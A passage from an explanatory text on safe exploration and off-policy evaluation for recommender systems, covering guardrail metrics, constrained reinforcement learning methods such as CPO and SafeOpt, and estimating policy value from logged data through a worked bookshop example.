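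The choice of reward causes a different kind of failure. Suppose 1,000 customers visit four times a month and click on a recommendation in half their visits, for 2,000 clicks a month. A new policy promotes sensational titles, and customers now click in 60% of their visits but come only 3.4 times a month. Clicks rise to 2,040, so the policy passes any floor on clicks, even though visits have fallen by 15%. If visits keep falling, clicks will eventually drop too, but by then some customers will have left.

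### Guardrail metrics

Large sites deal with this last problem by protecting several measures at once. A guardrail metric, as Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* defines it, is one that a team monitors for unintended harm even when the measure it wants to improve goes up. Common examples are crash rates, loading times, complaints to customer support and uninstalls. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives the rule in its general form, for advertising auctions. For each guardrail k, the owner sets a maximum tolerated deterioration τₖ, and a policy is eligible only if

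Gₖ(π) ≥ −τₖ for every k,

where Gₖ(π) is the change in that metric relative to the baseline. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRecTune*, use the same structure for Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles and videos: the system maximises the main metrics while the secondary ones must not fall below a set level.

The owner still has to decide how much evidence to ask for. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, distinguishes two tests that Spotify uses. An inferiority test lets a change through if there is no significant evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test lets it through only if there is evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin set in advance, such as 1% of sales. The first is easier to run, and new teams at Spotify usually start with it, but a team can pass it simply by collecting too little data. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026),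 in *Neutral Is Not Free*, make the same complaint about common practice in the industry. They propose a third rule for Meta, based on the expected loss:

expected loss = s · φ(m / s) − m · Φ(−m / s)

Here m is the estimated change, s is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The result is the average harm the site should expect from launching the change, with possible gains counted as zero. Meta's rule blocks a change if the expected loss is above 1% of the metric and sends it for review if the loss is between 0.3% and 1%. The table applies the three rules to invented results.

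| Estimated change (standard error) | No significant harm | No harm beyond 1% | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% (0.2%) | Fails | Passes | 0.50%, review |
| −2.0% (1.5%) | Passes | Fails | 2.06%, block |
| 0.0% (3.0%) | Passes | Fails | 1.20%, block |

The inferiority test rejects the small, well-measured loss and accepts the one that is probably four times larger. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but they would also stop a change that may be harmless, as in the last row, until the team has collected more data. That seems the right trade-off for an owner who worries about losses. A guardrail system that Airbnb described some years earlier also included a separate check on statistical power, a test's ability to detect a real change (InfoQ, 2021).

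Meta's thresholds are based on little evidence. Alcain and colleagues chose them to match an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, only three of which the committee had blocked. When they left out each experiment in turn and predicted its outcome from the others, they got all 14 launches right but only two of the three blocks. The rule is also meant for changes that should make no difference to users, such as moving to new software. Exploration is expected to make results worse at first, so an owner who applied the same thresholds to it might block it because of that expected drop.

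Limiting the loss from each launch does not limit the total loss. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns about small losses that accumulate unnoticed, such as 0.2% in a metric nobody watches. Twenty-five such losses would lower the metric by 4.9%. Losses also accumulate if each new policy becomes the baseline for the next one. Three launches that each lose the full 5% allowed would leave the site at 86% of its original performance, so the owner needs to keep the original baseline for comparison.

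The 42% in Rydberg's title includes experiments that merely failed to improve anything, as well as those that did harm, according to Spotify's definition page. Neither that page nor Rydberg's gives the share that failed a guardrail.

### Can a gain pay for a broken guardrail?

Companies disagree on this. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which AI agents propose, program and test changes to the recommender. The system combines several business aims into one score. A metric that gets worse stops a change automatically only if the harm is severe. If the harm is moderate, the change goes to human reviewers, who can let it through if the gain is large enough. The rationale is that strict vetoes reject good changes because of noise. Indeed, with 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting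 off at least one.

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) takes the opposite approach at NetEase, where AI agents improve the recommender of a gaming-community app. It rejects any candidate that breaks a protected limit, however good the candidate's main score is.

A combined score can hide a large drop in one metric. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* includes a guardrail that adds clicks to ten times the number of conversions (purchases or similar actions) and requires at least 97% of the baseline's total. Suppose the baseline gets 1,000 clicks and 50 conversions, for a score of 1,500. A policy with 1,060 clicks and 40 conversions scores 1,460, or 97.3% of the baseline, and passes despite having a fifth fewer conversions. An owner who cares about purchases should set a separate minimum for them. Using fewer guardrails or collecting more data is a better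 way to reduce the false alarms, although a small shop may not have enough customers to collect more data.

### Staged launches

In a staged launch, a site starts with a small traffic cap and raises it as the results come in. *OneLatent* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a new recommendation model that Kuaishou tested on its local-services advertising in September 2026. For seven days, 5% of traffic got the new model and another 5% served as the control group. Kuaishou has since extended the model to all traffic. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports larger tests on industrial recommenders, with 10% of traffic in each group. AgentX adds a stage before full exposure in which it releases a change to a small part of the traffic, monitors it for a minimum period and halts if the system becomes unstable.

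These caps apply to systems that had already done well in offline tests, so companies would probably give an untrained system less traffic.

Companies have so far automated the research more than the decision to expose customers to the results. NetEase's agents read papers, write code, train models and evaluate them offline, and completed 1,586 of these evaluations over several months. Engineers still choose which candidates go to a live test, and human reviewers decide whether a candidate gets full traffic. This process led to nine launches with documented gains. Google Discover's system prepares live tests automatically, but the people using the system must review each test before it starts.

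### Whose loss the limit counts

Most of these limits protect the owner first. A floor on profit protects customers only as far as their interests match the shop's, and the two can differ even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 30% of customers accept a paperback that earns the shop €4, while 25% accept a gift edition that earns €6. Switching to the gift edition raises profit per suggestion from €1.20 to €1.50. The switch would not breach a profit floor, though fewer customers now see a book they want and those who buy probably pay more. Jiang and colleagues' live test has the same gap. They report only ad impressions, advertising spending and estimated revenue, none of which shows whether users were more satisfied or came back more often.

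The average can also rise while one group loses. If regular customers make up 90% of the audience and gain 2%, while newcomers lose 10%, the average still rises by 0.8%. Rydberg lists this among the patterns Spotify sees repeatedly. The remedy there is a guardrail for the affected group, but the owner has to think of the group beforehand, and a small group takes longer to measure.

To protect customers directly, an owner could set minimum levels for outcomes customers care about, such as finding something they want, and limit how long each person stays in a test group. Moving people out after a week would prevent anyone from having a useless service for long, but it would also make it harder to learn whether months of poor recommendations drive people away, which is the loss owners fear most.

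## Safe exploration in the wider reinforcement-learning literature

Robotics researchers face a harsher version of the site owner's problem, since a helicopter that tries its controls at random will crash and stop learning. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the harm it causes within acceptable bounds. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) treat it as part of a field concerned with tasks where reasonable performance or respect for safety limits matters during learning, after it, or both. The danger need not be physical. Their examples of disaster include a company's bankruptcy, and a bookshop driving away its customers would also fit.

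García and Fernández divide the methods into those that change the objective and those that keep it but change how the learner explores. Methods in the first group maximise the worst possible result, accept a lower average in return for less variation, or maximise the average subject to a constraint. Methods in the second either use a measure of risk to steer the learner away from dangerous actions or give it outside knowledge through initial estimates, demonstrations of the task or advice from a teacher.

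A shop that starts from its logs is using outside knowledge. Mitos set its initial estimates from old purchases and then explored by the Boltzmann rule. The survey describes almost exactly this sequence. If a shop instead trains a whole policy from its log before launch, the log serves as a set of demonstrations. Their quality is uneven, because the log includes the old recommender's mistakes, whereas a teacher shows how to do the task well.

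García and Fernández point out that initial knowledge does not make later exploration safe, because the learner will reach situations that the examples never covered. They see a use for a teacher in those situations, which can be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert. In their own method, the learner compares each situation with those it already knows and follows the teacher when the nearest match is too distant. They tested it in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* on business management, parking, pole balancing and helicopter hovering tasks. A later version hands over to the teacher gradually, because waiting until the distance passes a fixed threshold could be too late. A shop could use its baseline policy as the teacher and fall back on it for unusual baskets.

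A minimum total reward set by the owner, by contrast, is a constraint on the objective. Starting from logs and limiting losses therefore serve different purposes, and a shop needs to do both.

A year after the survey, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among a few practical research problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. The paper notes that epsilon-greedy exploration does nothing to avoid danger, and that a learner that explores by a consistent plan could do more harm than one that acts at random. The remedies it suggests include demonstrations, practice in simulation, free exploration only where the worst outcome is bearable, and a trusted policy that can recover from whatever the learner tries.

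### Constraints on an average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score to the usual model. Besides its reward, every action has a cost C(s, a), such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, J(π), among those whose expected discounted cost stays within a limit d:

J_C(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ · C(s₁, a₁) + γ² · C(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

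Suppose the bookshop sends its recommendations by email and has to decide how many to send each week. Customers who unsubscribe from the list never rejoin it. The last column is calculated from the weekly rate.

| Emails a week | Weekly profit per subscriber | Unsubscribe each week | Still subscribed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.10 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2 | €0.18 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 3 | €0.24 | 0.4% | 81% |
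| 4 | €0.28 | 0.7% | 69% |
| 5 | €0.30 | 1.0% | 59% |

If the owner accepts an average of 0.3% of subscribers leaving each week, the most profitable policy is to send two emails in half the weeks and three in the other half. That loses exactly 0.3% and earns €0.21. LinkedIn's cap on expected unsubscriptions is the same kind of constraint.

The shop doesn't know the table in advance, so it needs a way to learn within the limit. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price, λ, for each unit of cost. The learner maximises J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), and after each round it adjusts the price:

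λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d) )

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, and η sets how fast it moves. Suppose the shop can measure every rate perfectly, starts with a price of zero and each week adds €10 to the price per unsubscription for each percentage point over the limit. It sends five emails in the first week, four in each of the next two and three in each of the following fifteen. The price then reaches €30, where two and three emails are equally attractive, and the shop alternates between them from there. It ends up with the right policy, but it has been over the limit for 18 weeks and lost about 8% of its subscribers, when the limit allowed about 5%. Starting at €50 would have avoided the breach, but the shop would have spent 20 weeks sending fewer emails than the owner allowed.

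*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attaches a warning to these methods for this reason: a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Their method, CPO, predicts the cost of a new policy from data gathered with the current one, π_k, and allows only small steps:

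maximise E[ A(s, a) ]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ κ

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and A_C is the equivalent for cost. Both are averaged over the states that π_k visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there. D measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the current policy's, and κ is the largest difference allowed. If estimation errors push a policy over the cost limit, the next update may be used solely to reduce the cost. A shop that started at one email a week would make more emails slightly more likely at each update, until the predicted loss reached 0.3%.

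Achiam and colleagues also prove how far a single update can overshoot:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an overshoot of 1.3 when γ is 0.9 and 140 when γ is 0.99. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

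CPO did much better than this in simulation. Achiam and colleagues had simulated robots run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the simpler tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually, but its cost jumped when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the penalty could not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties were even harder to get right. The same robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

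Researchers are still trying to stabilise the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces it with techniques from control engineering, so far only in simulation. *SGPC* (2026) reports safety costs that generally stay below the limit "after convergence", but a site owner also bears the consequences of what happens before convergence.

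### Going only where there is a way back

A limit on average cost treats permanent losses the same as recoverable ones. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from the difference between them. Most exploration methods assume that a learner can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

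Their definition imagines that someone recalls the learner at an unpredictable time T. An exploring policy π_o is safe at level p if there is a return policy π_r such that

Probability( the learner gets back to its home state by following π_r from where it was at time T ) ≥ p

The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about its surroundings. Moldovan and Abbeel show that a simpler rule, a list of forbidden states, isn't enough, because the same state and action can be part of a safe policy and of a disastrous one. The learner must also be able to find its way back. If the road home is to the left in one possible world and to the right in another, and the learner can't tell which world it is in, it shouldn't set out.

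Checking whether any policy meets the definition is computationally intractable in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the definition with a stricter condition that a computer can check, which subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is unsure what an action will do. This condition keeps the learner safe but may rule out some harmless routes.

They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a real stretch of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. An explorer with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. One that had to keep a 98% chance of getting back reduced its uncertainty by 7,680 units, and one that had to keep a 70% chance reduced it by 35,975. This is one landscape, but the unrestricted explorers also did worse on randomly generated maps.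 Caution can speed up learning when an accident would end it. The same applies to a recommender, because a customer who leaves supplies no more data.

On the mailing list, the home state is "still subscribed", and nobody returns from "unsubscribed". If the recall comes after exactly a year and the owner wants p = 0.9, sending two emails a week just passes and sending three fails. The half-and-half policy that was best under the weekly limit also fails, because losing 0.3% of subscribers a week would leave only 86% of them after a year.

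### Expanding from what is known to be safe

SafeOpt, the method of Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, leaves out transitions between states and asks only which options are safe to try. It needs at least one option known to be safe, a minimum acceptable reward h, and an assumption that similar options give similar rewards. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, predicts the reward of each option with an error bar that narrows as results come in. If ℓ(x) is the bottom of the error bar for a safe option x, then another option x′ also counts as safe when

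ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two options and L is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. Among the safe options, SafeOpt looks at those that might be the best and those that might prove others safe, and tries whichever has the widest error bar.

The shop can apply this rule to its weekly unsubscribe rate, with the signs reversed because a high rate is bad. Suppose the owner will tolerate a rate of 0.6% and assumes that one more email adds at most 0.3 percentage points.

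- At one email, the shop measures a rate of 0.10% ± 0.02. Two emails can then lose at most 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42%, so they are safe to try. Three might lose 0.72%.
- At two emails, it measures 0.20% ± 0.04. Three can now lose at most 0.54%.
- At three emails, it measures 0.40% ± 0.05. Four might lose 0.75%, so the shop stops at three.

With 10,000 subscribers, it takes about ten, five and six weeks to get error bars this narrow. The shop never breaks its limit, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.3 points. Under the earlier limit of 0.3%, the shop could never move beyond one email, although two are safe. Even with a perfect measurement of 0.10%, adding the assumed 0.3 points gives a possible rate of 0.40%. If the assumption were too low, the shop could exceed its limit despite having a proof that it wouldn't.

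Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe options and finds one nearly as good as the best it can reach this way. It may miss a better option if reaching it requires trying others that it can't show to be safe.

SafeOpt was also tested on film recommendation, using ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Other users' ratings supplied the starting model, and a film counted as unsafe if the user rated it below the overall average. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, beginning with *The Empire Strikes Back*. An unrestricted method chose more varied films, but its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe suggestion. The test was easier than a live site, though, because SafeOpt could suggest only films the user had already rated, which people tend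 to have picked for themselves, and it received a rating after every suggestion. On a live site, most customers who ignore a recommendation leave no sign of whether they disliked it.

Later work has made the approach more general and less wasteful. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires that the agent be able to return from any state it visits, so that a rover can explore an unknown map. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* checks whether an option is safe only when another algorithm proposes it.

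Among the successors, SOOPER, introduced by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, comes closest to the situation of a shop with logs. It starts with a cautious policy, trained on recorded data or in a simulator, and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a deliberately high estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the sum is below the limit, the learner may take the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The learner trains in a model of its environment, where each run ends when the cautious policy takes over, so it learns to avoid needing the fallback when it can do better safely.

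SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy had been trained under slightly wrong conditions. On a real remote-controlled race car, it earned about twice the cautious policy's reward. In another simulated test, the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps, about as many as the suggestions Mitos makes in a year. The safety proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the error bars are right, and the practical version estimates them from the disagreement among several neural networks. The car also returned to the start after every attempt. Wendl and colleagues list learning without such resets as an open problem, which a recommender would face because customers remember last week's suggestions.

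Current benchmarks give a shop little evidence of how these methods would perform on a website. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) builds its overview of the field around constrained decision processes. The standard tests of such methods use simulated robots, and the constraints in *CRAX* (2026) concern hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and boundaries. *SB-TRPO* (2025) trains each policy for 20 million steps, which would take Mitos more than ten years. Demonstrations do help on these tests. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), demonstrations reduced the constraint cost on one task from 392 to about 29, though another task was hard for every method.

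### Small losses and single disasters

The worst harm a robot can do is usually a single irreversible act, whereas a shop's harm is usually a sum of small losses that nobody would notice individually. An average-cost constraint therefore suits a shop fairly well, and for ordinary lost sales the owner hardly needs the other safe-exploration methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the 2016 paper's definition of an accident, which requires results that are "harmful and unexpected". A sale lost to planned exploration doesn't fit this definition, because it is expected and does little harm by itself.

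The contrast does not fully hold even for robots. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of robot tests, is designed around budgets for the expected total cost. A robot can therefore touch a hazard many times and still pass.

On the shop's side, the obvious exception is a customer who never returns, though the owner can express this loss as a sum of money. If the owner discounts future profit by about 10% a year and counts the weeks until each customer unsubscribes, a subscriber is worth about €33 at one email a week, €45 at two, €40 at three and €25 at five. A learner that maximised this total would choose two emails without any constraint, while one that maximised only this week's profit would choose five. A long enough horizon therefore prevents much of the harm that a safety rule is meant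 to prevent. The loss is harder to measure when customers stop visiting a shop because, unlike those who unsubscribe, they give no date or reason.

An offensive suggestion is harder to control with a limit on average cost. For example, a customer who has bought a book about coping with a stillbirth might then see a recommendation for a book of baby names. If one suggestion in 100,000 were this bad, Mitos would make one about every 19 days, and the average would still stay within any ordinary limit. SafeOpt's reasoning fails here too, because the two books are similar by most measures, and their similarity makes the suggestion cruel. The better model is the robot helicopter in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which has a fixed routine that overrides the learner near the ground. A shop can likewise ban certain pairings before the learner chooses. According to the paper, however, such rules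 work only when the designers can list the dangers in advance, and a catalogue of 15,000 titles has over 100 million pairs.

Harm to a vulnerable user may not be recorded as a loss. A customer with a gambling problem who keeps buying books of betting systems counts as a success on every measure in the log. A safety constraint needs a measure of harm that the shop can record, but here the reward rises with the harm. It would not help to limit emails, set a minimum profit, or require that the customer can always be returned to "still subscribed".

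*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses missing records of harm by studying how to learn from data with few or no violations. A language model writes the cost function, and the researchers keep 100 unsafe examples per task to check it. Their tasks are again simulated robots, where a collision is easy to recognise. A shop would have to get its unsafe examples from people who know what the harm looks like before the learner started exploring.

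## What a log can and cannot show

SafeOpt and SOOPER both start from something already known to be safe. A shop would have to find its own safe starting point in its log, and how much it can learn from the log depends on how it chose the recommendations recorded there.

### Three kinds of log

A purchase log from a site with no recommender records what customers bought and in what order, so the shop can see what they buy unprompted. The log contains no direct evidence of what a recommendation would change, because nobody received one.

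A fixed-rule log comes from a recommender that always shows the same item in the same situation. The log shows how well that rule does, but not how the same customers would have responded to other items. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems often work this way because choosing at random from a big catalogue is inefficient and risky.

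A randomised log comes from a recommender that chooses partly by chance and stores the probability of each choice, called the propensity. The shop can use such a log to estimate the sales of policies it has never run. The Mitos log would qualify as a randomised log if the shop had kept the probabilities from its Boltzmann draws.

Suppose a shop shows each visitor one book, either a thriller or an atlas. Half the visitors have used the search box before the suggestion appears (searchers) and half have not (browsers). The recommender picks the book at random, with higher odds of the thriller for searchers and of the atlas for browsers. Buying any book counts as a sale, and every sale is worth the same.

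| Visitor | Book shown | Propensity | Showings | Sales | Sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Thriller | 0.8 | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Searcher | Atlas | 0.2 | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Browser | Thriller | 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Browser | Atlas | 0.8 | 800 | 80 | 10% |

For simplicity, we assume these sales match the true rates exactly. We also assume that before the shop had a recommender, 36% of searchers and 4% of browsers bought something.

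### Customers who were about to buy anyway

An owner who ignores the first column will find that the thriller led to 330 sales in 1,000 showings and the atlas to 170. The atlas sells better to both groups, but the thriller seems almost twice as good because the recommender mostly showed it to people who had come to buy. This is called confounding. Whether a visitor has searched affects both which book they see and how likely they are to buy, so the raw comparison mixes the effect of the book with the effect of who saw it.

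Comparing searchers with searchers solves the problem here only because the log records who searched. If an employee had picked the books based on unrecorded impressions of the customers, the shop could not separate the groups afterwards.

Confounding also inflates the credit a recommender gets. Of the 320 sales to searchers who saw the thriller, about 288 would have happened without a recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but may have been about to search for a hat anyway.

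One study used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people to estimate how many recommendation clicks would have happened anyway. It examined over 4,000 products that had a sudden jump in visitors while direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed flat, so a general rise in demand for both products can't explain the extra clicks on the recommendation. For these products, the study estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommender. Products that suddenly become popular may attract unusual visitors, so the share could be different for the rest of the catalogue.

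Advertising has the same problem. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis report large field experiments at eBay in which search ads returned only a fraction of what conventional estimates suggested. Most of the ad spending went to frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not affect.

### Weighting each sale by its propensity

With stored propensities, the shop can correct for the recommender's preferences. Let π₀ be the logging policy, the one that produced the log, and π the new policy that the shop wants to evaluate. For a log of n lines, the inverse-propensity estimate is

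V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the situation, the item shown and the reward on line i. The ratio is the importance weight. Here each line is a single choice; over a sequence of choices the weights multiply, which makes the estimate much less stable.

To evaluate a policy that shows everyone the atlas, the shop gives the thriller lines a weight of zero. The atlas lines get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 for searchers and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for browsers:

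Atlas to everyone: (90 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 27.5%

Thriller to everyone: (320 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 2,000 = 22.5%

The atlas is now ahead by the correct five percentage points. Only one searcher in five saw it, so each of those visitors must be counted five times.

To see why the method works in general, let P(s) be the share of visitors in situation s. The average contribution of one line is

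Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π₀(a | s) · [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ] · R(s, a) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s) · R(s, a) = V(π)

Each situation-item pair appears in the log in proportion to π₀, and the weight divides by π₀, so π₀ cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many logs of the same kind it averages to the new policy's true value.

The calculation for the atlas doesn't use the first column of the table, so the shop would still get 27.5% if it had lost the record of who searched but kept the propensities. If it had lost the propensities too and assumed that each book had a 50% chance, it would get 170 / 0.5 / 2,000 = 17%, the confounded figure again. Storing the propensities avoids this error and adds only one number per line to the log.

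An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single log. The estimate for the atlas has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, against 1.0 if the shop had shown the atlas to all 2,000 visitors, because much of it comes from 90 sales that each count five times. The standard error of the gap between the two policies is about 2.8 points, so a real log of this size could easily put the wrong book ahead.

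### Removing the atlas

The cancellation works only if π₀ is above zero wherever π is. The logging policy's support is the set of situation and item pairs where π₀ is above zero. Suppose the shop had instead followed a fixed rule of showing everyone the thriller. Its log would contain 400 sales to 1,000 searchers and 50 sales to 1,000 browsers, and every propensity would be 1.

| New policy | True sales rate | Estimate from the thriller-only log |
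|---|---|---|
| Thriller to everyone | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Thriller to searchers, atlas to browsers | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Atlas to everyone | 27.5% | 0% |

The estimates rank the policies in exactly the wrong order, because a policy that uses the atlas more is better but gets a lower estimate. Tanaka and colleagues prove the general rule for rankings of several items. On average, the estimate falls short by exactly what the new policy would have earned from choices the logging policy never made. An owner who relied on these estimates would never stop showing the thriller, much as the greedy learner gave up on the bread book.

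A log may not be enough to evaluate a new policy even if every item appears in it often. Suppose the rule always showed the thriller to searchers and the atlas to browsers, and each book got 1,000 showings. However long the rule ran, the log would contain no data on the opposite policy, which shows the atlas to searchers and the thriller to browsers. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) uses a case like this to prove that evaluation can be impossible. It constructs two worlds that produce identical logs, although the opposite policy earns nothing in one and the maximum in the other.

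In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) compare three ways to deal with missing support. A shop can remove the unsupported items from consideration, predict their rewards from other items, or consider only policies that stay close enough to the log. They found restricting the policies particularly effective. Of the three, only predicting rewards might let the shop discover the atlas, but the prediction would rest on an assumption, for example that atlases sell like other reference books.

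### Replaying a random log

The inverse-propensity estimate suits a policy that stays the same, but a learning system's later choices depend on its earlier results. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) handles this by replaying a log in which every item had an equal chance of being shown. For each line of the log, the learner is given the recorded situation and chooses an item. If its choice matches the item in the log, the learner receives the recorded reward and updates itself. Otherwise, the line is discarded and the learner does not update.

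Since the logging policy did not depend on the visitor, every line is equally likely to match. The matching lines are therefore a fair sample of what the learner would have encountered on the live site. Li and colleagues prove this for bandit problems.

When the log isn't uniform, the shop can first make it uniform by discarding some lines at random. In the example, it would keep all the lines for the less common choices and a random quarter of the others, leaving 200 in each row. The policy that shows everyone the atlas matches 400 of these 800 lines, with 90 + 20 = 110 sales, or 27.5%. Replay gives the right answer again, but the 400 lines it uses are only a fifth of the original log.

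For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo's front page showed randomly chosen articles to a random share of visitors, producing a log of about 40 million lines. Li and colleagues used this log to replay the policy Yahoo was using for other visitors at the time, and got click rates very close to its live click rates. They had to count repeated views of the same article as one, because visitors under the live policy often saw the same article repeatedly, while those in the random group seldom did. A random log may therefore not show how quickly people tire of a repeated suggestion.

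Replay's main drawback is that it wastes data. With K items, it keeps about one log line in K. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at any moment, which leaves around two million usable lines. Mitos has 15,000 titles, so even a completely random recommender there would produce only one usable line every 2.8 days.

### Treating a change of rule as chance

Many sites have never chosen at random, but almost all have changed their rules at some point. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, make use of these changes. If a site shows one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, with equal traffic, then someone looking back over both days can treat each ad as if it had a 50% chance. The propensity becomes the share of the whole period in which the site would have shown that item in that situation. The estimate is

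V̂(h) = average of r / max( π̂(a | s), τ ) over all lines, counting only rewards where the new policy h would also have chosen a

Here π̂ is the estimated propensity, and τ is a floor that stops rare choices from getting very large weights. The floor lowers the estimates for rarely shown items. In the example, τ = 0.25 would reduce the weight on the searchers' atlas sales from 5 to 4 and the estimate for the atlas from 27.5% to 23%. Strehl and colleagues summarise this as "underestimate, but don't overestimate". It is an early form of pessimism, which gives low scores to choices with little data in the log.

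The method relies on two main assumptions. Visitors and their responses must come from the same distribution throughout the period, and the sequence of rules must not depend on the data used for the evaluation. A shop breaks the second assumption when it drops a book after a disappointing week. If the poor results were due to chance, the log will have no later data on that book to offset them.

The first assumption is the harder one for a shop to meet. Take the same table, but let the searchers be December visitors and the browsers June visitors. In December people are buying presents, and 40% or 45% of them buy something. In June only 5% or 10% do. The shop promotes the thriller throughout December and the atlas throughout June, with 1,000 visitors in each month, and records 400 sales and 100 sales. Over both months, each book has an estimated propensity of 0.5:

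Thriller to everyone: 400 / 0.5 / 2,000 = 40%, when the truth is 22.5%

Atlas to everyone: 100 / 0.5 / 2,000 = 10%, when the truth is 27.5%

The worse book now looks four times as good, and the protection against overestimates has failed because the assumption behind it was false. If the shop added the month to the description of the situation, each book would have no support in one of the months, and the estimates would fall to 20% and 5%. Neither would be too high, but the thriller would still rank first. If the shop had alternated the books day by day within each month, the same calculation would give the correct 22.5% and 27.5%. Langford and colleagues state that when a site rotates several policies, the choice of which policy runs when must not depend on the visitor's situation.

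In a later version of the paper, with Lihong Li as co-author, the researchers check the method against 64.7 million random Yahoo events. They replayed a learning algorithm on this log to create a non-random one, then used the non-random log to estimate the value of a different policy. The estimates were reasonably accurate for a wide range of τ, even though the algorithm learned from the data and so broke the second assumption. Because the articles kept changing, the researchers had to split the log into periods with a fixed selection. An owner who splits a log by season does something similar, and then has support only for what the shop varied within each season.

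Strehl and colleagues also tried the method on web advertising, with about 880,000 ads. An ordinary click predictor, free to choose any ad, had an estimated click rate of zero. This could simply reflect a lack of log entries for the ads it chose, but they also examined its choices and found them implausible. A policy limited to ads the log had already paired with the page had an estimated click rate of 1.93%, compared with 1.54% for a random choice among those ads.

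### Sites that randomised on purpose

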